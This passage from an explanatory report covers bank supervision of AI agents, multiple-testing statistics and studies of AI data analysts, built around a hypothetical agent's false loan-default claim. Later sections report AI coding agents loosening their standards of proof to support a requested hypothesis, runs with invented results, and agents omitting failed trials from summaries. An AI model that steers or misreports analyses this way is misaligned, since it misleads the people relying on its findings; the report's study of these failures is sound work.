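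These figures also apply only until the agent changes, for example through a vendor's update. According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC therefore encourages tests that allow for changing behaviour, different responses to similar prompts, deliberate attempts to mislead the system, and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact).

Repeated runs show whether an agent's findings are consistent, but not whether they are true. If the invented agent always counts payments under new reference numbers as missed, it may report the same false pattern in 100 out of 100 runs, and a validator who saw only those runs might conclude that the pattern was real.

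One form of testing in the OCC's framework is "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) grades another system's output. It is cheap enough to use on thousands of outputs. But a judge given only the agent's table is no more independent than a second copy of the agent. A judge with access to the repayment ledger would be more useful, although most of the benefit would come from the ledger.

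Banks can also monitor an agent after launch. Morrison Foerster notes that this monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Averages can easily hide such events. If an agent matches 99.8% of 50,000 invoices correctly, its monthly report will look excellent even if its only note about loan defaults is false.

### Human oversight

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts on its own, and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the text, which would be in-the-loop oversight.

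In either arrangement, the reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject the system's outputs or halt its actions, and the OCC warns against reducing the job to "a nominal click". A heavy workload can leave too little time for this. A reviewer who approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare two invoice numbers but not to investigate a claim about defaults. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. However, 20,000 approvals with no rejections could mean either that the system is very accurate or that the reviewer has stopped reading the outputs.

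For agents, the OCC also suggests controls such as narrow permissions, limits on how many actions the system may take in a given time, and a switch to shut it off. These controls help when the danger is an agent's actions. For example, an agent might send the same payment 500 times, and a limit of 20 payments an hour would contain the damage. The controls would not help with the invented loan sale, because the agent's note would still be in the managers' inboxes after the agent was shut off.

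The sale would nominally have a human in the loop, because a loan manager has to approve it. The manager has the authority to refuse and perhaps the expertise to judge the claim, but the only information available is the agent's own table. To meet the OCC's description of a capable reviewer, the manager would need figures from the repayment ledger, or a colleague who had looked at them.

The OCC comes closest to recommending checks on individual outputs in its advice on consumer protection. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the agency is concerned about AI systems that give customers false information about fees, rates or account status. As safeguards, it suggests limiting what a system may state automatically and requiring verification where the impact is higher. A bank could sensibly extend these safeguards to the information its systems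 give its own managers, because a wrong default rate in a $400 million loan sale could cost far more than a misquoted $35 fee.

### What the framework requires

The framework creates no new requirements or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will almost certainly read it anyway to see what examiners may ask. Law firms recommend doing so, and although they sell advice on the subject, their recommendation makes sense.

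An examiner who finds a weakness may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank should correct a problem. Crowell & Moring explain that OCC and FDIC standards, in effect from 2 November 2026, allow this notice only for an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the framework is therefore not enough by itself.

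The criteria for financial risk allow a notice before any loss occurs. If an examiner learned that the hypothetical bank was about to sell $400 million of loans because of one unchecked note, the examiner could perhaps call that an imprudent practice. Whether the risk was material would depend partly on the bank's size and the price it accepted. But examiners would probably not hear about the sale until afterwards.

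### Rules in the UK, Canada, Singapore and the EU

Regulators in several other countries have either covered AI in their general rules on models or written separate rules for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, covers AI in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) covers it in Guideline E-23, *Model Risk Management* (2025). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines specifically for AI. The EU's AI Act is a binding law that covers most of the economy.

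| | Status | Generative AI | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK: PRA SS1/23** | In effect since 17 May 2024, for banks with permission to calculate their capital using their own models | No exclusion. The definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs. | Independent validation and approval, with a process for exceptions |
| **Canada: OSFI E-23** | Final since September 2025; takes effect on 1 May 2027 | No exclusion. The definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. | A risk rating and a review, with more work for riskier models |
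| **Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI risk management** | Proposed in November 2025, with a 12-month transition after the final version | Expressly included, along with AI agents | An assessment of how much the use matters, and testing in proportion |
| **EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | In force since August 2024, but the duties for high-risk uses such as consumer credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027 | Included if the system's purpose is high-risk | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the firm using it assigns competent people to do so |

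The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The PRA also took the opposite approach to the US agencies on simple rules, asking banks to consider applying relevant controls to important rule-based methods even when these do not count as models. A bank would therefore gain less in the UK than in the US from showing that its agent is not technically a model.

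Article 14 of the AI Act gives the most specific description of what a human overseer should be able to do. These abilities include understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output correctly, and deciding to disregard it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence casts doubt on it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

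### Which rules reach the invented loan sale

If the hypothetical bank has a national charter, the OCC's framework applies to the agent, but only as a guide to what an examiner may ask. If the bank has a state charter, its state regulator's version applies instead. SR 26-2 does not cover the agent in either case.

SR 26-2 could still apply to something the bank builds from the agent's note. If the credit team added "changed payment processor" to the statistical scorecard it uses for new loans, it would ordinarily have the new version validated before using it, because the scorecard is a conventional model. Selling $400 million of existing loans because of the same claim involves no new model, so it doesn't prompt validation. The bank could face more scrutiny for a small adjustment to future lending than for an irreversible sale.

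The British and Canadian rules would give a cautious risk officer more grounds to object. The agent would probably count as a model under both, although a bank might dispute this for a system that mainly handles text. The risk officer could argue that estimating defaults is a new use, so the bank must first validate the agent for it. Validation would delay the sale but would not verify the claim about these borrowers. Singapore's proposed guidelines would also cover the agent, with the same limitation.

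The AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not apply to the bank in this example, because the relevant category covers systems intended to assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and the bank lends to mid-sized companies. The rules could apply if some borrowers were sole traders. Under Article 25, a firm that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a user's. A bank might do this without realising it if it began using its invoice agent to rate sole traders.

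The AI Act has a rule that requires people to verify a single output before acting on it, but for a very different technology, remote biometric identification. When a high-risk system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of a face, Article 14 forbids the firm or authority using it to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. None of the financial rules compared here has an equivalent for a claim about borrowers, however large the sale that depends on it.

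## Why a pattern found by searching needs fresh data

None of the financial rules above would require the hypothetical bank to check the agent's claim about payment processors before selling the loans. The main reason to check it is that anyone who makes enough comparisons in a set of borrower records will find large differences due to chance, and these look the same in a table as real ones.

Suppose the agent can see 40 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, such as whether it changed processor, exports goods or rents its premises. The agent could compare default rates on each fact and on each of the 780 pairs of facts, which makes 820 comparisons. If none of the facts is related to default, and luck alone produces a noteworthy difference in 5% of comparisons, the agent will still have about 41 patterns to report. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu use a similar example in *Backtesting*, an article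 on trading strategies. They point out that a researcher who tries 100 variables cannot apply the cut-off that suits a single variable, because some of the 100 will clear it by chance. The problem is old, but Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) observe in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that AI agents make this kind of exploration easy.

### The chance that a reported pattern is real

A test's significance level is the chance that a pattern due only to luck passes. Its power is the chance that a real pattern passes. For example, suppose 2% of the bank's borrowers normally default, so a group of 300 would usually have about 6 defaults, and the agent reports any group of that size with at least 11. An ordinary group reaches 11 by luck about 4% of the time, which is the significance level. A group with a true default rate of 4.5% reaches 11 about 80% of the time, which is the test's power to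 detect a difference of that size. Researchers usually set the significance level at 5%, and the calculations below use the same level.

The calculation also needs a prior, which here means the share of candidate patterns that are real before anyone tests them. The chance that a reported pattern is real is then:

(prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × significance level)

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are real and pass. The denominator adds the share that are false but pass. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this reasoning famous by applying it to medical research, with extra terms for bias and for several teams pursuing the same result.

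Suppose 1 in 100 candidate patterns is real, and the test passes 80% of real patterns and 5% of false ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are real and 80 of those pass. Of the 9,900 false candidates, 495 pass. The agent therefore reports 575 patterns, of which about 14% are real. The 5% significance level is the share of false candidates that pass, but people often mistake it for the share of reported patterns that are false. That share is about 86% here, because false candidates far outnumber real ones.

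The prior of 1 in 100 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows the answer for other priors, both for patterns that pass only the original search and for patterns that also pass tests on fresh data.

| Share of candidates that are real | After the search | After one pass on fresh data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% |
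| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 80% |

The agent's explanation is that a business short of cash might switch processor to get its money sooner. This could be a reason to choose a higher prior, but it would be a better reason if somebody had suggested it before looking at the data. A language model can generate a plausible explanation for almost any pattern, including the opposite of this one. If the switchers had defaulted less often, the explanation might have been that well-run businesses shop around for lower fees.

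### What fresh data adds

To get from 14% to 72%, the bank takes the 575 reported patterns and tests each one on data that played no part in finding it. Of the 80 real patterns, 64 pass. Of the 495 false ones, about 25 pass. That leaves 89 patterns, of which 64 are real. In the formula, the 14% from the search becomes the new prior:

(0.139 × 0.8) / (0.139 × 0.8 + 0.861 × 0.05) = 0.72

A second round on yet more fresh data leaves 51 real patterns and about one false one:

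(0.721 × 0.8) / (0.721 × 0.8 + 0.279 × 0.05) = 0.98

Each test a pattern passes multiplies the odds that it is real by the test's power divided by its significance level, which is 0.8/0.05, or 16. Odds that start at 1 to 99 become 16 to 99 after one pass, 256 to 99 after two and 4,096 to 99 after three.

The bank loses some real patterns in reaching this confidence. Of the original 100 real patterns, 49 fail either the search or one of the two rounds of testing. Still, a pattern that passes the search and then fails its first fresh test has only about a 3% chance of being real.

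*Most Published Research Findings Are False: But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) argues that replication raises the chance that a finding is true. It also cites a survey from genetics, where researchers had searched widely for links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 reported links that scientists had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

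The second test only helps if it uses new data. Any pattern that passed on last year's records, real or false, will pass on the same records again, so the odds stay at 16 to 99 however often the bank repeats the test. A better formula or a more capable AI model does not help much if it works from the same defaults.

Testing a pattern on old and new data together is a subtler mistake, because the larger sample makes the test seem more thorough. Suppose the bank adds a second year of records to the first and tests both years together. A false pattern that appeared by chance in the first year is still helped by that year's data, so it passes the combined test about 40% of the time instead of 5% (assuming two years of equal size and a test for higher defaults only). Passing the combined test therefore raises the chance that the pattern is real from 14% to just under 30%, whereas passing on the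 second year alone would raise it to 72%. Once the pattern has passed on fresh data, the bank can sensibly pool the years to estimate how large the difference is.

The bank also has to define the test exactly before it looks at the new records. "Recently changed processor" could mean within three, six or twelve months, and "default" could mean 60 or 90 days late, which gives six versions of the test. If the versions were independent and a false pattern had a 5% chance of passing each one, it would have a 26% chance of passing at least one. The versions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

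### Errors that fresh data repeats

The formula holds only if false patterns pass by luck alone. If the agent is mistaking unmatched payments for missed ones, it will do so next year too, and the false pattern will pass every time it is tested on new records from the same process.

Even a few such errors can limit how confident the bank should be in a pattern that passes every test. Suppose 10 of the 9,900 false candidates come from recording faults that recur in fresh data. After the search and two fresh tests, 51 real patterns remain, along with 10 produced by faults and one that passed by chance. A remaining pattern is therefore real 82% of the time, compared with 98% without the faults. Further rounds of testing would lower the 82%, because each would remove some of the real patterns but none of those produced by faults.

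Comparing the note with the repayment ledger would catch a fault of this kind, but it would not show whether the pattern arose by chance. If 11 of 300 switchers defaulted by chance when 6 would be usual, the ledger will correctly show 11 defaults, even though next year's switchers will be no riskier than other borrowers. The bank therefore needs a separate source to rule out recording errors, and separate borrowers or a separate period to rule out chance; next year's ledger would meet both needs.

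### Objections to the formula

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, criticize Ioannidis's use of this reasoning. They agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they find his argument partly circular. They think his model weakens the evidence from each study so much that hardly any study could make a claim probable.

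The simpler formula here has a related flaw, which is that it uses only the fact that a pattern passed. It treats 11 defaults in a group of 300 the same as 30 defaults, though luck would almost never produce 30. So 14% is an average over everything the search reports, and a very strong result is more likely than that to be real, at least if the records are sound.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* takes up another objection, that patterns differ in size and are not simply real or false. Switchers might default at 2.1% when everybody else defaults at 2.0%. The claim that they default more often would be true, but it would be no reason to sell $400 million of loans. The bank should first decide how large a difference would justify the sale, then test for a difference at least that large.

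### Choosing the best of many results

An agent that tries hundreds of analyses will probably report the most impressive result, which tends to look stronger than the true effect. The mathematics is clearest for trading strategies. Traders judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. They usually estimate it with a backtest, a simulation of what the strategy would have earned in the past.

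A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but one year of data gives an annual estimate with a standard error of about 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best estimate among *N* independent strategies of this kind:

(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 1,000 strategies, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 3.09 and 3.38, and their weighted average is about 3.3. A researcher who tests 1,000 worthless strategies on one year of prices should therefore expect the best one to show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.3, which would be exceptional if it were real. With only ten strategies, the expected best ratio is 1.57.

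More data reduces this inflation slowly. With five years of prices instead of one, the highest Sharpe ratio among 1,000 strategies with no skill falls by a factor of the square root of five, but it is still about 1.5. Bailey and colleagues use this relationship to limit how many strategies a researcher should try on a given amount of data. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies is almost sure to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 but no skill.

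Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction that replaces the usual benchmark of zero with the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* trials without skill would reach. This benchmark is the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the estimated probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the benchmark. It depends on the gap between the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio and the benchmark, the length of the record, and how lopsided or prone to extremes the returns are.

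A trading experiment illustrates the correction. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had an AI agent compose 100 strategies for US shares and recorded every one tested. Including the comparison strategies, there were 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over 2017–2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares. The benchmark for 102 trials was 1.21. The gap of 0.48 is about 1.07 standard errors over five years, which gives a probability of 0.86, below the customary 0.95. Over the next four years, which the agent had not seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It returned 4.7% in total, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

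Without the record of the other trials, a reader would have compared 1.69 with zero and arrived at a probability above 99.9%. The finding is doubtful only because of the number of trials, which no one can work out from the winning result.

An AI agent may not record everything it tried. It can try an idea, drop it and try another before its user sees any output, and a summary written afterwards may leave out the failures. *VST* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that look for trading strategies, reports on the best 20 of 852 portfolios. Its developers knew the total but had kept only a summary figure for each portfolio, not its returns, so they could not compute the full correction for the search. A user can't rely on the agent to make this correction either. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains that the set of analyses an agent corrects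 for depends on what it saw in the data.

When records do exist, the benchmark can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) compared AI trading models with the market, with 545 recorded trials and only 139 days of test data. The benchmark for one strategy was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and no strategy came near it. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best rule had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, no better than expected from luck.

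Even with a complete record, people can disagree about how many trials to count, because trials are rarely independent. If an agent tests a 50-day average and then a 51-day average, the two tests are nearly the same. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used a clustering method to reduce 2,304 related trials to 9 independent ones. Counting all 2,304 would have more than doubled the benchmark for the same spread of results. Someone who wants a strategy to pass can therefore argue for a low count, and challenging it takes some expertise.

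The correction also doesn't detect bad data. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's price, and it passed with a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a probability of 1.00. It did even better on the held-out years because they contained the leak too. The unmatched payments in the loan case would go undetected in the same way.

Counting trials favours people who commit to a claim before testing it, because a single trial needs no correction and the benchmark goes back to zero. The agent's note has to be corrected for its 820 comparisons, but a loan officer who writes down the claim about processors, fixes the definitions and tests it once on next year's defaults does not have to make that correction.

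### The dispute over published patterns in finance

Finance researchers have searched the same share prices for decades and disagree about how much of what they found is real. They look for factors, which are company characteristics that predict share returns, such as a low price relative to assets. The usual test divides the estimated return by its standard error to get a t-statistic. A value of about 2 corresponds to the 5% significance level.

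Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) argue in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3.0 because researchers have already searched so extensively for factors. They conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

In the earlier example, with a prior of 1 in 100, raising the hurdle to a t-statistic of 3.0 increases the chance that a reported pattern is real from 14% to 61%. If no real pattern exists, the t-statistic goes beyond 3.0 in either direction in only 0.27% of tests. But a test with power of 0.8 at the old hurdle has power of about 0.42 at the new one, so more than half of the real patterns go unreported.

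Published patterns also tend to weaken. In 2016, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff documented a decline in stock returns after the patterns predicting them were published. Part of the decline may occur because the original returns were partly luck, as the best result of many trials is likely to be. But investors also read journals, and when they buy the shares a paper favours, they push up the price and remove the profit. In that case the pattern was real but stopped being useful.

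By contrast, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, report that most factors replicate, that they also work in a new data set covering 93 countries, and that the large number of factors strengthens the evidence. Despite the arithmetic above, a large number can strengthen the evidence if many of the factors are variations on a few themes (they find 13) and the variations agree, since each one then lends some support to the others. The investment firm Alpha Architect, in *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*, gives their replication rate as 82%, against 35% in more pessimistic work.

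Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reaches a similar view with a simple calculation. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, starts from 29,000 strategies that he and two co-authors built mechanically from accounting data, without any theory. If all of them were worthless, about 5% would have a t-statistic above 2, but 33% did. Luck can therefore account for at most 5/33, or 15%, of the strategies above that threshold. There are also too few results near zero for more than 56% of the 29,000 to be worthless, which lowers the bound to 9%. Chen assumes that researchers with theories do at least as well as blind searching, so at least 91% of published findings of this kind should be true.

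Much of the disagreement is about what "false" means. Harvey and colleagues count 158 of 296 published factors as false because they miss a strict threshold for statistical significance. Chen calls a factor false only if its true average return is zero, and many real factors miss a strict threshold because the data are too noisy. When he simulates the model that Harvey and colleagues estimated, only about 9% of the factors with t-statistics above 2 are false by his definition. I think Chen has the stronger argument here, because missing the threshold doesn't show that a factor's true return is zero.

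The two sides also weight companies differently. Many studies count every share equally, so tiny companies dominate the results. According to the Substack post *Pockets of Replicability*, the smallest companies make up 61% of US companies by number but only 3% by value. The post also reports that when a re-examination of 452 published patterns gave these companies less weight, 65% of the patterns missed even the ordinary hurdle. Chen's own bound on false findings rises from 9% to 41% when he weights companies by size and makes no other adjustment.

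A pattern can be real without being profitable. Chen tests whether the returns differed in the past, not whether the difference is stable or the published explanation is right. He cites work showing that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs. Similarly, even if the invented bank has found a real difference in defaults, it still has to work out a good price for the loans.

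Chen's result is also consistent with the 14%. If at most 56% of the mined strategies are worthless, the prior is at least 44%, and the formula gives a chance of about 93% that a reported pattern is real. Accounting data seem to contain many real return patterns, and researchers have decades of prices to test them on. Nobody knows whether a few months of invoice payments contain nearly as many real patterns.

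If the agent kept a full log, the bank could estimate how much of the list might be false. In the example with a prior of 1 in 100, 575 of 10,000 candidates passed, or 5.75%. By Chen's bound, up to 5/5.75, or 87%, of those could be false, which is close to the true 86%. If a third of the candidates had passed, the bound would be only 15%, and the bank could have much more confidence in the list.

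### Controlling false discoveries across a list

Statisticians have methods for setting the significance threshold when they run many tests. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) distinguishes two error rates they may want to control. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the proportion of reported patterns that are false.

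The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the family-wise error rate, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 820 comparisons, each would need a p-value of no more than 0.05/820, or about 0.00006, to count as significant. Few real patterns in a modest loan book could produce a p-value that low.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict procedure in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate. The analyst sorts the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if there is no real pattern, and compares each with a threshold that rises down the list. For ten tests and a target of 5%, the thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.1. The last p-value below its own threshold is 0.014, so the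 analyst reports that result and every result before it in the list. The analyst therefore reports three patterns, compared with one under the Bonferroni correction and five with no correction.

The procedure can fail when tests depend on each other in certain ways. A stricter version from 2001 works under any kind of dependence, but for 820 tests it divides the p-value thresholds by about seven. Chen thinks this extra strictness is unnecessary for share returns and notes that its inventors described it as "very often unneeded". Both versions need the p-values of all the tests, including those that found nothing, so, like the deflated Sharpe ratio, neither works if the agent kept no log.

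A false discovery rate is also a poor guide for a single large sale. A 5% rate over a list of 20 patterns means that about one is false on average. That is acceptable if a bank plans to investigate all 20, but less reassuring if it sells $400 million of loans based on one of them. That pattern may have barely passed the statistical threshold, and such patterns are the most likely to be false.

### Reusing a holdout

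The bank can avoid most of this by setting aside some borrowers' records, called a holdout, before the search starts and testing the agent's claim on them afterwards. But if the agent adjusts a failed claim and the bank retests it on the same records enough times, the agent has in effect searched the holdout too. Bailey and colleagues make the same criticism of holdouts in finance, where nobody counts how many strategies a researcher tried before one passed.

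Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed a way to use a holdout many times, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst works freely on one set of records, the training set, but never sees the holdout and can check findings against it only through a program called Thresholdout. Suppose the agent finds that 5% of switchers in the training set default and submits that figure to the program. The program compares it with the rate in the holdout. If the two are within a set distance, it returns the 5%. If not, it returns the holdout rate with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

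An agent that gets its own figure back learns almost nothing about the borrowers in the holdout, so it cannot fit its next claim to them. The noise added to the other answers limits what it learns from those. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person.

The method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that this number grows with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows roughly four times as many. That limit is high for a technology company with millions of users but may be too low for a lender. The paper proposes an alternative that answers only yes or no and so reveals less about the holdout data.

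Noise is a further problem for a small loan book. If the holdout contains 300 switchers, 6 of whom would normally default, noise of one percentage point equals three defaults, half the usual number. The method also requires accurate holdout records. If the borrowers' payments went through the same faulty matching, their records will support the same false claim.

The invented bank's main obstacle is that its agent had read access to all the invoices and payments from the day it started, so there is no holdout unless someone withheld part of the data beforehand. The bank can still test the pattern on loans from a business it has since acquired, or on records from an earlier period that the agent never read. Otherwise it has to wait for new defaults, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what it stands to lose by selling too soon.

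## Tests of analyses produced by AI systems

While the bank waits for new defaults, it can look at how often claims from AI analysts hold up when someone checks them. The earlier estimate of a 14% chance that a pattern like the agent's is real assumed that the agent calculates correctly and reports its results fairly. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in science, social science and finance, so their results are only a rough guide for a lender.

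### Accurate numbers and weaker interpretations

Kosmos is an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it runs AI agents for up to 12 hours to analyse the data and read published papers. It then writes reports in which each statement cites the code or paper it is based on.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis in their own way or search the literature themselves. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate varied by type of statement. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

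| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis, which interprets the data and literature together | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had put into a cool, torpor-like state. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals almost exactly matched those of the human team. Kosmos then concluded that the brain was not making more of these chemicals from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not establish this, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

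The invented agent's note also combines data analysis, in its table of default rates, with synthesis, in its story about businesses short of cash and its advice to sell. A manager who recalculates a few default rates and finds them correct may then trust the whole note. But the sale depends on the synthesis, and about four in ten statements of that type in the Kosmos reports were wrong.

The 57.9% comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 77%. Edison Scientific also ran the evaluation of its own product and chose the three reports. An expert who reanalyses the same dataset may not notice faults in the records.

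### Why the same data give different conclusions

Two analysts can disagree about the same records without either making a mistake. Suppose 12 of the 300 borrowers who changed processor default, or 4%, while about 2% of other borrowers do. One analyst reports that switchers are twice as likely to default. Another notices that 200 of the switchers are restaurants, which default at 5% whether they switch or not, and that the other 100 default at the usual 2%. These rates account for all 12 defaults, so the second analyst reports that switching makes no difference. A bank that wants to know which loans are risky can use the first answer, but it needs the second if it wants to know whether a change of processor is a warning sign.

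*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much AI analysts' results can vary with such choices. The study used three datasets and four models, two from the Claude 4.5 family and two from the Qwen3 family. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The other two concerned the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

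For each dataset, every AI analyst received the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. Each analyst decided how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for and how to calculate uncertainty. An AI auditor then read the full log of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Even among the runs that passed, estimates in the television study ranged from negative to positive, so someone who saw only one run could have reached either conclusion.

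The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but it may also have been lenient towards work that resembled its own. Bertran and colleagues say that how to evaluate AI auditors is still an open question.

Because extra runs cost little, the bank could also test the claim by asking for 20 separate analyses of the same borrowers. If the results disagreed, the bank would learn that the answer depends on choices nobody has discussed, though agreement would not prove the claim.

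### Instructions that change the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told the AI analysts. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Others asked for analyses that supported it, and the strongest encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest prompt than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the television study and 66 points in the programming study. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

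The audit removed part of this bias. It rejected 57% of runs under the strongest prompt, compared with 23% under a neutral one, but the runs that passed still leaned towards the hypothesis.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used newer systems and identified where the bias enters the analysis. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.7) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5), whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question with the same data. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts, and the researchers classified the written conclusions by hand.

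| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe the hypothesis" (paraphrased) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| "Select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis" (paraphrased) | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the third prompt, the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could easily be due to chance.

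Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by dropping its standard of proof. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions included a rule it had set beforehand, such as requiring at least four of six results to be significantly negative. Under the third prompt, only two of the 20 did. Without a rule, the agent could describe the same mixed estimates as support. In a few runs, it kept a rule but loosened it.

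This experiment covers one question and one dataset, so Codex's resistance may not apply to other tasks. The agents could also search the web and may have found the published results. This makes the similarity between their estimates and those of the human teams weaker evidence of skill.

Asher and colleagues had already studied the problem in a working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) summarize that paper in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. According to their summary, coding agents usually behave consistently under normal prompts but become easier to steer when a prompt presents trying different analyses as a valid way to explore the data.

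At the invented bank, a loan manager who tells the agent "I suspect these borrowers are risky" would probably change its analysis little. But if the manager asks it to "find the analysis that best supports a sale", the agent might write a confident memo from the same default rates that would otherwise have led to a cautious one. Senior managers who read only the memo could not tell that the request had shaped it, so they should also ask for the prompts and all the estimates.

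People can also steer a result earlier, when AI labels the data. For example, an analyst might have a model mark which of 5,000 customer emails show financial distress, then test whether distress predicts default. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) warns that a researcher can adjust the prompt, settings or output format until the desired result appears. It proposes committing to the analysis in advance and running it on the next model to be released, for which nobody has yet been able to tune a prompt. That model would still be labeling emails from the same borrowers, so the bank would need new default data to rule out a chance result.

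### Open-ended research

In the steering experiments, people chose the question and supplied the data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left much more to the agents. Each agent received the central question of one of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the underlying model, extra computing credit and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

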